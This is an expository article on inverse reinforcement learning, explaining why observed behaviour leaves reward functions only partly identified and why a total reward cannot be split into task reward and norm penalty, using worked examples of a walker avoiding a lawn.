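# Telling Rewards from Norm Penalties in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

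## Inverse reinforcement learning, norms and sanctions

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. A reward function gives each act a number for what the agent gains or loses by it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to the control theorist Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost function it was minimising. Economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s, and Ng and Russell first formally stated the machine-learning problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

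People use these methods for different purposes. The examples in Kang (2026), *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, include economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health researchers who want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and engineers who want a machine to drive as expert drivers do. The engineers mostly need a reward that reproduces the driving, and it does little harm if the drivers' real motives were different, but the health researchers need to know the physicians' actual motives. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reproducing behavior from learning motives and write mainly with the latter in mind.

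Norms make it harder to infer what a person wants from what she does. A physician who never prescribes a certain drug may think it dangerous, or she may think it harmless but expect her colleagues or a licensing board to punish her for prescribing it. An algorithm that fits a reward to her prescriptions will give the drug a low reward in either case. In the second case, a researcher who interprets the low reward as her medical judgement will be wrong. The low reward is then an *absorbed penalty*, meaning that the algorithm has recorded the expected punishment for breaking a norm as part of what she wants for her patients.

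### The decision process

Most of this work models the agent with a Markov decision process, in which the agent acts step by step and its surroundings change in response. The agent might be a person walking through a park.

- The *states* $s$ are the places where she can be.
- The *actions* $a$ are the steps open to her.
- The *transitions* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They depend on where she is and what she does now, and not on how she got there (hence "Markov").
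- The *reward* $R(s,a)$ is what she gains or loses by taking that action in that state.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less.

Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state. This matters when the transitions change, but adds nothing within one environment, because one can average the reward over the possible next states.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ describes her behaviour: the probability that she takes action $a$ when she is in state $s$. The *value* of a policy is the discounted reward she can expect from following it, and the Q-value is what she can expect if she first takes a particular action and then follows the policy:

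$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

A muddy step can have a high Q-value if it leads somewhere pleasant, because the Q-value includes both the immediate reward and expected future rewards. An observer who sees a walker take the step learns something about this total but can't be certain how the walker feels about mud. Cao and colleagues consider separating immediate rewards from future ones the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

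One more quantity is useful. The *occupancy measure* records how often each state and action occurs under a policy, with later occurrences counting for less:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

A policy's expected discounted reward is the sum of each entry of $\rho_\pi$ multiplied by the matching reward, $\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a) R(s,a)$. In this sum, the agent's behavior appears only in $\rho_\pi$ and its motive only in $R$. If $R$ is the sum of two parts, the expected discounted reward of any policy splits into the same two parts.

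In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is known and the aim is to find a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, the aim is to find the reward $R$ from the policy, or from a record of behaviour from which to estimate it, given the states, actions, transitions and discount factor. Kang points out that the observer's data contain states, actions and next states but never rewards, and that this gap makes the problem inverse.

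### Optimal and soft-optimal agents

Inferring a motive from an act requires an assumption about how motives lead to acts, called a behavioural model. In the simplest model the agent is *optimal*, meaning that in every state she takes an action with the highest Q-value, computed on the assumption that she acts optimally afterwards. This is a strong assumption about people, who make mistakes and know only part of their situation. An optimal agent also typically sticks to one action in each state, so an observer can learn which action she ranks first but not by what margin.

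A *soft-optimal* agent chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. Her action probabilities are proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\beta\big)}.$$

The number $\beta > 0$ sets how noisy she is. As it shrinks towards zero she becomes an optimal agent, and as it grows her choices approach a coin toss among all the actions. (Notation varies a good deal. Cao and colleagues write $\lambda$ for this $\beta$, and Kang uses $\beta$ for the discount factor.)

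The exponential form follows from assuming that at each step the agent earns, on top of the reward, a bonus of $\beta$ times the entropy of her choice, where entropy measures how evenly she spreads her probability over the actions. In each state she then chooses the probabilities $q(a)$ that maximise $\sum_a q(a)Q(s,a) + \beta H(q)$. At the maximum, $\beta \log q(a)$ equals $Q(s,a)$ plus a constant that is the same for every action, and dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives the formula above. Here $Q$ is a "soft" Q-value, which counts future entropy bonuses along with future rewards. The Boltzmann-rational agent applies the same exponential to the ordinary optimal Q-values instead.

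Skalse and Abate suggest reading the bonus for randomness as a rough stand-in for a person's limited competence. For example, a traveller who might miss a connection may sensibly prefer the direct train to a slightly faster route with changes. Economists instead assume that the agent always takes the best option, but that whims the observer cannot see add a random amount to the value of each option at each step. Kang shows that if these random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the two accounts produce exactly the same behaviour, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them.

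### Norms, sanctions and penalties

A *norm* is a shared rule that requires or forbids certain conduct, so a common habit is not necessarily a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to.

A *sanction* is what others do to someone who breaks a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* lists correction, open disapproval, gossip, ostracism and even violence. The social-science encyclopedia entry *Norms* adds material sanctions such as fines, and also counts rewards for good conduct, which the definition above excludes. Not all scholars separate norms from sanctions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines a behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern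 of sanctioning suggests it. Separating the two terms is useful, though, because it allows for a person who follows a norm with no sanction in view.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) define a norm as a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns either compliance or violation. Their simulated agents live beside an apple orchard and a river. One norm is a prohibition on taking apples on another agent's land, and another is an obligation for agents in the cleaner's role to clean the river soon after it gets dirty. The function needs the history because a single step isn't enough to tell whether an agent has neglected a duty that arose earlier.

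Now the two kinds of motive can go into one equation. The *task reward* $r$ is what the agent would gain or lose from an act if no norm applied to it. The *norm penalty* $p$ is the loss she expects from breaking a norm, written as a negative term. Their sum is the *total reward*, which is what her choices respond to:

$$R(s,a) = r(s,a) + p(s,a), \qquad p(s,a) \le 0,$$

with $p = 0$ wherever the act breaks no norm she knows of. If a sanction is all she has to fear, the size of the penalty is the chance, as she sees it, that others will sanction her, times what the sanction would cost her. Her beliefs matter here, and the actual enforcement matters only through them. A tourist who has never heard of the rule has no penalty at all, while someone who wrongly imagines inspectors behind every tree has a large one. Oldenburg and Tan build this in: their agents subtract from their individual reward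 a cost of violation, weighted by how strongly they believe that the norm is in force.

The designer of an artificial environment can specify task rewards and norm penalties separately. *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether learning agents acquire norms, has separate terms for rewarding progress towards a goal and penalizing norm violations, and keeps public sanction signals distinct from both. One of its experiments suggests that a penalty may not show up as consistent rule-following. Without penalties, the agents nearly always completed the task on a familiar layout, but seldom while respecting the norm. With penalties, they completed the task far less often, and completed it while respecting the norm only slightly more often. The experiment also switched a collision penalty on and off, so the norm penalty may not account for the whole drop in task completion. The designers could look up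 which term was which, but an observer would have to infer this from the trained agents' movements alone.

A norm can also be modeled as a *constraint*, which limits what the agent may do instead of penalizing it. A driver in a hurry can park on the pavement and pay the fine, but a constrained agent must choose the best policy among those that stay within the limit, however much task reward it could gain by exceeding it (the formal setting is a constrained decision process). *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats social norms this way, and uses demonstrations by agents that respect the constraints to learn a cost function that represents those constraints.

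### Three reasons for complying

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, ask readers to imagine a cafeteria in a foreign country, where a diner carries her tray to a rack at the far end. Perhaps she expects a scolding if she leaves it on the table, or would be ashamed to leave it even in an empty room. Or perhaps she has no wish to leave it, because she likes a clear table or was walking that way anyway. The title calls norms constraints, but people in the model can and do break them, so the norms act more like penalties.

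If a diner returns her tray only because she fears a sanction, her motive lies in $p$, and she leaves the tray when she is alone in the room and expects no sanction. An *internalised norm* is one that a person follows even when she expects no sanction. A diner who has internalised the rule returns her tray in the empty room too, but she would leave it in a country where the staff clear the tables and no such rule exists. A diner who has no wish to leave her tray would return it even in that country, because her motive is all in $r$ and doesn't depend on whether the cafeteria has a norm.

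Internalised norms are the hardest to fit into the equation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms, the sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people brought up under a norm come to need to conform to it and feel guilt or shame at the thought of deviating, so outside sanctions no longer play a part. This guilt would not arise without the norm, so by the definition above it belongs in $p$, even though no other person inflicts it. One could reply that a person who cares about returning trays simply wants to return them, and that an accurate account of her wants should include this. This can't be resolved from the algebra alone, because in Oldenburg and Tan's model the cost of violation represents the agent's intrinsic motivation to comply and occupies exactly the place where a fine would go.

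People's motives are also less clear-cut than Parsons supposed. The same encyclopedia entry reports mixed evidence that people act on their own normative beliefs, and often they act on what they believe others think they ought to do. The philosopher Bicchieri argues that people prefer to conform provided they expect others to conform and to approve of conformity. Someone like that may return her tray without any threat, but may stop once she sees that nobody else does.

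The equation also assumes that $r$ doesn't change when a norm comes into force. Tan and Ong's experiment suggests that ordinary people don't think of wants this way. They showed online participants in the United States two illustrated stories, one about a tray and one about litter, and asked how likely various wants, norms and actions were. The participants' estimates of what a character wanted depended on whether the norm existed. With the want held fixed, their estimates of what the character would do also depended on the norm. So the participants seemed to think that a norm affects behaviour partly by changing what a person wants and partly independently of those wants. This is evidence about folk psychology, which may be wrong about what motivates people, but it's a reason to treat the simple sum as a modelling choice.

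### Identifiability

An observer may fail to find the reward because she has not watched the agent for long enough, a problem she can fix by watching longer. Cao and colleagues note that if the agent keeps returning to every state, the frequency of each action in each state converges to the agent's true policy, so the observer can eventually learn that policy as precisely as she likes.

Even perfect knowledge of the policy may not be enough to determine the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes how several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite. A reward is *identifiable* if the observed behaviour determines it uniquely, given unlimited data and some stated assumptions. Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour also produce the same data,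 so a better algorithm could not use those data to tell them apart. Kang therefore calls non-identification a fact about the model rather than a quirk of any estimator. Its best-known source is potential shaping, which uses a function of the state to change the reward without changing optimal behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that research on identifiability and research on limited data are partly separate, with the former mostly mapping the whole set of rewards that fit and the latter examining how much data a given method needs.

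Under that definition, identifiability depends heavily on the "stated assumptions". A stronger assumption can make an unidentifiable reward identifiable, but the answer is then only as good as the assumption. If the behavioural model is wrong, more data can make the observer more confident in a false answer. Ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that someone who only wants a good policy can accept several candidate rewards, as long as optimizing any of them gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

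Norms raise the problem in everyday life. Someone crosses a park every morning and always walks around the lawn, although cutting across it is shorter. An observer who has watched for years and can predict every step may still be unable to tell whether this person dislikes walking on grass or fears a fine.

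## What behaviour reveals about the total reward

An observer must know the walker's total reward $R$ before splitting it into task reward and norm penalty, but even perfect knowledge of her behaviour leaves much of $R$ undetermined.

### Optimal agents

Take an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state she is in. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition in matrix form. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when she always takes action $a$, $P_\pi$ the matrix when she follows her policy $\pi$, and $R$ a column with one reward per state. Then $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

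$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ \ge\ 0.$$

The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state under her policy. Each row of the inequality requires the expected value of her next state to be at least as high under her policy as under action $a$, so she never gains by taking $a$ once and then returning to her policy.

Many rewards satisfy these inequalities. Amin and Singh sort the reasons into three classes:

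- **Constant rewards.** Someone who gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any policy, so every policy is optimal for her, including the one the observer saw.
- **Rescaling.** Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes nothing. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment.
- **Several rewards that fit one policy.** Two rewards can agree about the best action everywhere in this park and disagree in the next one.

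Amin and Singh regard rescaling a reward as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. Other rewards fit the same observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *experimental* unidentifiability, because a further experiment may remove it.

Cao and colleagues point out that if the reward may also depend on the action, the observer can fit any behaviour by assigning a positive reward to whatever the agent did and zero to everything else. To get a single answer, Ng and Russell proposed a maximum-margin rule, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as requiring the expert's cumulative reward to exceed that of any alternative policy by a margin. The rule produces a definite reward, but the walker's actual reward may not be the one with the widest margin.

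### Soft-optimal agents

A soft-optimal agent reveals more, since how often she picks an action depends on how much better it is. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains hidden, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Her soft value in a state, which counts entropy bonuses, is

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

The sum here is also the denominator of her action probabilities, so $\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta\big)$. Taking logarithms gives

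$$\beta\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Now replace $Q(s,a)$ by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and solve for the reward:

$$R(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Of the quantities on the right, the observer lacks only $V$, since the usual set-up takes $\beta$ as known too. Unfortunately $V$ can be anything. Choose any numbers $v(s)$, put them into the formula in place of $V$, and call the result $R$. For this reward, the immediate reward plus the discounted next $v$ comes to $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Feeding that into the soft-value formula gives

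$$\beta\log\sum_a \exp\Big(\frac{\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)}{\beta}\Big) = v(s)+\beta\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = v(s),$$

because the probabilities sum to one. So $v$ satisfies the equation that defines the value function for this reward, and Cao and colleagues prove that no other function does. The soft-optimal policy for the reward is therefore $\pi$, whichever $v$ the observer chose.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward has $nk$ entries. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. The $n$ missing numbers are the values, one per state.

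Subtract one of these rewards from another and the policy term cancels:

$$R_2(s,a)-R_1(s,a) = \Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s'), \qquad \Phi = V_2 - V_1.$$

This is potential shaping, with $\Phi$ as the potential. In each state $s$ the agent gains $\Phi(s)$ and loses $\gamma\Phi(s')$, where $s'$ is the state she moves to. On the next step she gains $\Phi(s')$, which, after discounting, exactly cancels that loss. Over her whole life the discounted changes add up to the potential of her starting state, whatever she does, so they give her no reason to act differently.

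Kang credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite tables to general state and action spaces, where the reward is also undetermined on events that never happen under the optimal policy. In practice, the reward is also hard to infer for events that hardly ever happen. The inferred reward differs by about $2.3\beta$ between someone who breaks a rule once in a thousand chances and someone who breaks it once in ten thousand, and an observer needs a very long record to tell those rates apart.

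### One walker and several rewards

Suppose the park has two states, the path and the lawn. At each step the walker chooses which one to be on next, and she always gets there. Let $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. The table shows how often she makes each choice, and two rewards given by the formula, both with $V(\text{path})=0$.

| Where she is and what she does | Probability | Reward if $V(\text{lawn})=0$ | Reward if $V(\text{lawn})=-4$ |
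|---|---|---|---|
| On the path, stays on it | 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| On the path, steps onto the lawn | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.30 |
| On the lawn, steps back to the path | 0.8 | −0.22 | −4.22 |
| On the lawn, stays on it | 0.2 | −1.61 | −3.61 |

With $V(\text{lawn})=0$, the rewards are the logarithms of the probabilities, so they reproduce the policy. In the other column, each Q-value is the reward plus half the value of the next state. On the path, staying has a Q-value of −0.11 and stepping onto the lawn has −0.30 − 2 = −2.30. Exponentiating gives 0.9 and 0.1. On the lawn, stepping back has −4.22 and staying has −3.61 − 2 = −5.61. The gap of 1.39 makes stepping back four times as likely as staying, which gives 0.8 and 0.2, so both columns produce the same policy.

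The columns imply very different motives. If $V(\text{lawn})=0$, she dislikes stepping onto the grass and would rather not linger there. If $V(\text{lawn})=-4$, she barely minds the step but hates being on the lawn. The observer could even set $V(\text{lawn})=+4$, in which case both choices open to her on the lawn have positive rewards and only the reward of −4.30 for stepping onto it keeps her off.

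Some algorithms settle the question through an unstated assumption. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward, implicitly take the value function to be constant. This amounts to assuming that the agent is myopic, meaning that it considers only the current step.

### A second discount factor or environment

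To separate immediate reward from future value, the observer needs data in which the reward stays the same but the future consequences, or their weight, change. Suppose a second walker has the same reward but a discount factor of zero, so her choices depend only on immediate rewards. She steps from the path onto the lawn 10 per cent of the time, like the original walker, if $V(\text{lawn})=0$ is right, and about 45 per cent of the time if $V(\text{lawn})=-4$ is right.

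The observer can also work backwards from behaviour to rewards. If the short-sighted walker does step onto the lawn 45 per cent of the time, her log odds are −0.20, which is the difference in immediate reward between the two steps. The original walker's log odds are −2.20, so the other −2.00 must come from the future. Since she discounts the future by half, the lawn's value is 4 below the path's. These differences fix every reward in the table up to a common constant.

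For the general case, Cao and colleagues call two decision problems *value-distinguishing* if the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad\text{for all } s,a$$

forces at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ to be constant. The left side is a change to the reward that leaves behaviour alone in one problem, and the right side is a change that leaves it alone in the other. A non-constant solution would be a change that neither agent's behaviour could expose. If the condition holds, the two policies either determine the reward up to a constant or turn out to be incompatible with any shared reward.

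There are $nk$ equations and $2n$ unknowns, so the condition usually holds when actions have varied enough effects on where the agent goes. It fails if her actions don't affect the next state, because then she has no future consequences to weigh. A second walker with a discount factor of 0.49 would only just satisfy the condition. Her behaviour would be so close to the original walker's that small errors in the estimated probabilities would hide the difference between them.

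The agents must also have the same reward. If a walker moves to a park with higher fines, the new park doesn't count as a second environment in this sense, because her total reward has changed too. Observers also rarely know one person's discount factor, let alone the discount factors of two people with the same reward.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses the case of several experts. Each additional expert adds $n$ unknown values but also $nk$ observed equations, and the observer can recover the shared reward if the combined system leaves only the constant undetermined. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee transfer even when the reward is not fully identified.

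A known deadline can replace the second agent. At the last step before the deadline, the only future reward is a final payoff, which the observer must know, so the agent's choice reveals differences in immediate reward much as the short-sighted walker's does. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, prove that behaviour under a known deadline determines the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the agent can reach every state by a common date, and her possible action sequences divide her time among the states in enough different ways.

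### Assumptions about the reward

Another way to narrow the set is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The reward formula must then give the same number for every action in a state, which restricts $V$ severely. Behaviour can refute this assumption. In the park, the assumption implies that the log-odds of choosing the lawn over the path are the same from both places. They are −2.20 from the path and −1.39 from the lawn, so no state-only reward fits this walker.

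Where a state-only reward does fit, it may still not be unique. Two states are linked if both are reachable in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked, provided that transitions are deterministic or that each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states. In a world that alternates strictly between mornings and evenings, no morning state is linked to an evening state, and adding $c$ to the reward of every morning state while subtracting $c/\gamma$ from that of every evening state leaves behaviour unchanged.

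Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, tries to learn the split between reward and potential. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from those of a learning agent, using a score made of a state-only reward and a shaping term. Kang shows that in a deterministic environment, when training reaches its exact optimum, the score equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which the observer could have obtained by counting the expert's choices. Recovering the reward from the score also requires that the true reward depend only on the state and that the states be linked. If any of these conditions fails, recovery is no longer guaranteed.

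Econometricians mostly take a different route. Their dynamic discrete choice models, which put random whims in place of the entropy bonus, leave the same ambiguity. Magnac and Thesmar resolve it with an *anchor action*, one action in each state whose reward the researcher declares in advance. In Rust's model of bus-engine replacement, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model's specification. If the anchor action $a_s$ has reward zero, the reward formula becomes

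$$V(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s') - \beta\log\pi(a_s\mid s).$$

This supplies one equation for each of the $n$ missing values, and because $\gamma<1$ the equations have exactly one solution. Putting $V$ back into the formula gives the reward of every other action.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair as long as the environment and the discount factor stay fixed. But suppose the observer sets the reward for choosing the path to zero, both from the path and from the lawn. She then infers rewards of −2.26 for stepping onto the lawn and −1.45 for staying there, and predicts that a short-sighted walker with the same reward would step onto the lawn about 9 per cent of the time. If the true rewards are those with $V(\text{lawn})=-4$, the right figure is 45 per cent. The researcher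 therefore needs a good reason to believe the anchor. An invoice provides one for the price of a new engine, but there is seldom comparable evidence for the reward of staying off the grass.

The same goes for other conventions that pick one reward from the set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* chooses a least-squares reward. This choice makes clear what the method estimates but adds no information about the agent.

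### Environments chosen by the experimenter

Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. For example, a psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze and watch the mouse again. Each experiment adds a set of inequalities like Ng and Russell's, and only rewards that satisfy all of them remain possible. If the experimenter can choose any transitions for a fixed set of states and actions, a small (logarithmic) number of experiments recovers the reward up to scale and a constant, which is the most that can be recovered. If she must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the one expected to be most informative at each step does nearly as well as the best possible selection.

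The guarantee requires an agent who behaves optimally in every maze and whose reward is attached to the same states throughout. It excludes an agent with a constant reward, because any behaviour is optimal for her, including behaviour that appears goal-directed. An optimal agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of her reward. A soft-optimal agent's behaviour does, but only relative to her noise level $\beta$. Doubling both $R$ and $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged, so the results of Cao and colleagues fix the scale only because they assume $\beta$ is known.

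### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues compare data sources by which changes to the reward would leave the data from each source the same. They let the reward depend on the next state too.

| What the observer learns | What she still can't determine |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among the possible next states |
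| Noisy choices between pairs of trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards on transitions that can't be reached |
| The exact total reward of each trajectory | Shaping with zero potential in every starting state, and rewards on transitions that can't be reached |

Noisy behaviour reveals more about the total reward than optimal behaviour does when the agent's chance of making a mistake depends on how much reward it loses. An agent that chooses at random a tenth of the time, whatever is at stake, reveals no more than an optimal agent.

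Skalse and colleagues count the ambiguity as harmless whenever every reward that fits the data gives the same result. It is harmless for finding the best policy in the original environment, since neither shaping nor dividing the same average reward differently among outcomes changes which policies are optimal. It may matter for predicting behaviour under new transitions. For example, a walker who loses 1 on average by taking a shortcut may lose 1 every time, or 10 on the one occasion in ten when she lands in mud. The two rewards are equivalent until a drought dries the mud, after which she would still lose 1 under the first but nothing under the second. The ambiguity always matters for finding out her motives, as the columns of the park table show.

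Even the reassuring result about optimal policies depends on how people discount future rewards. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider agents who give a reward $t$ steps away a weight such as $1/(1+t)$, which fits human behaviour better than $\gamma^t$. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent prefers it to going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent prefers to go home. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents who discount in such ways, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify even the correct optimal policy.

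The same ambiguity arises with language models. *IR$^3$* (2026) tries to reconstruct the reward behind a model's training on human feedback by comparing its responses with those of a baseline model. It assumes that training multiplied the baseline probability of each response by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$ and then rescaled the results to sum to one. Under that assumption, the ratio of the two probabilities gives the reward up to one unknown number per prompt, which corresponds to $V(s)$. The paper acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same policy. *Learning from Failures* (2025) calls this a central limitation and claims that treating failure cases as extra constraints provably narrows the set of candidate rewards, though the narrower set can still contain more than one.

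These remedies recover only the total reward, and they do so only if the observer has the transitions right and the agent weighs norm penalties against other rewards instead of treating norms as hard limits. Suppose the observer has learned from a second walker's behaviour that $V(\text{lawn})=-4$, so that the original walker loses about 4 in reward at each step on the lawn. That loss may come entirely from wet shoes or entirely from the fear of a fine. Any task reward and norm penalty with the same sum would make both walkers behave exactly as they do.

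## Why the total reward does not split into task reward and penalty

The same problem arises for any agent whose choices respond only to the total reward, and the proof takes a few lines.

### The proof

With the total reward written as two parts, a soft-optimal agent's Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)+p(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s',a')/\beta\big).$$

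Kang proves that an equation of this form has exactly one bounded solution. Now take any function $d(s,a)$, add it to the task reward and subtract it from the penalty:

$$(r+d)+(p-d) = r+p.$$

The equation hasn't changed, so its solution hasn't either. The action probabilities depend only on that solution, so they also stay the same. The probability of any recorded walk is the probability of its starting point times the probabilities of the actions and transitions along the way, so it is unchanged too. The pairs $(r,p)$ and $(r+d,\,p-d)$ therefore fit every possible data set equally well.

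The argument doesn't require soft optimality. It works for any agent whose behaviour depends only on the sum of task reward and penalty, including one who is optimal or who discounts the future unusually. It would fail for someone who thinks carefully about wet shoes but forgets about fines until she gets one. But to use this difference to separate task reward from penalty, the observer would have to know how differently she treats the two.

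Moving $d$ between the task reward and the penalty does not change the total reward and has one free number per state-action pair, whereas potential shaping changes the total reward and has only one per state. So even an observer who knew $R$ exactly would have $nk$ equations for $2nk$ unknowns.

The definition of a norm penalty restricts $d$ a little. If the observer can tell which acts break no norm known to the walker, she knows that the task reward for those acts equals the total reward. For the forbidden acts, she knows only that the task reward is at least as large as the total reward, and it could be larger by any amount.

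The same difficulty arises in robotics. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, split a demonstrator's total reward into a task reward and a remainder that acts as a soft constraint. One of their tasks is to carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees. They call the general problem ill-posed because many pairs of reward and constraint make the same behaviour optimal. Their method relies on hand-chosen task features.

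### More data and more environments

Suppose an observer is comparing two splits with the same sum. By Bayes' rule, her odds after seeing the data are her prior odds times the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two splits. That ratio is always one, so the data never change her odds. If she starts out thinking that fear of a fine is twice as likely as dislike of grass, she will still think so however much behavior she observes.

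Observing the walker in new environments can reveal more about the total reward, but it can't separate the task reward from the penalty if both stay the same. The proof applies in every park with the same $d$. Amin and Singh call two rewards *behaviourally equivalent* if they lead to the same behaviour in every environment, and argue that such rewards aren't really different. Two splits of the same total reward are equivalent by this definition, but they can imply different behaviour if the park stops issuing fines. The definition doesn't cover this case because Amin and Singh's environments differ in their transitions, while abolishing a fine changes the reward.

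*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses a sum that looks more like the one for norms. In each task, a person maximises a task-specific reward, which the learner knows, plus an unknown part that she brings to every task. The unknown part covers her health, her finances and her wish not to violate moral and legal principles. The learner can't identify it from a single task, and repeating the task with the same known reward doesn't help. If the learner can choose tasks with different known rewards, it can identify the unknown part up to a constant. But this part still mixes different motives. A driver who avoids boxing in other cars when she parks may be considerate or may dread an angry note on her windscreen, and the unknown part would include both motives.

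### Three splits for one lawn

Each morning a walker either crosses a lawn or walks round it. Crossing saves her time worth 2 but carries an expected penalty of 3. Walking round is the baseline, with a reward of zero. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that fixing a baseline like this is harmless in a one-off choice. With $\beta=1$, her log-odds of crossing are $2-3=-1$, so she crosses on $1/(1+e)$, or 27 per cent, of mornings.

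The true split of her total reward is (2, −3), with the task reward first. The table compares it with two others.

| Task reward, penalty | What it implies about her | Crosses now | Crosses with the sanction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −3) | She is in a hurry and fears a fine | 27% | 88% |
| (−1, 0) | She dislikes grass more than she values the time | 27% | 27% |
| (0, −1) | She doesn't mind which way she goes, but slightly fears a rebuke | 27% | 50% |

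After ten thousand mornings, the observer would know the log-odds to within about 0.04, but all three splits would still fit the data. So would others, such as (10, −11), under which she would cross on almost every morning if the sanction were removed. Because the penalty can't be positive, the observer can conclude that removing it won't make her cross less often. But her crossing rate without it could be anywhere from 27 to 100 per cent, a range too wide to be much help to a park manager.

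Some predictions don't depend on how the total reward is split. For firms, *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2014) found that standard data don't separately identify the fixed cost of staying in a market, the cost of entering it and the scrap value on leaving. This ambiguity isn't quite the same as the walker's, because those amounts arise at different points in a firm's life. But in both cases, as *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) points out, some predictions can be identified even when the model can't.

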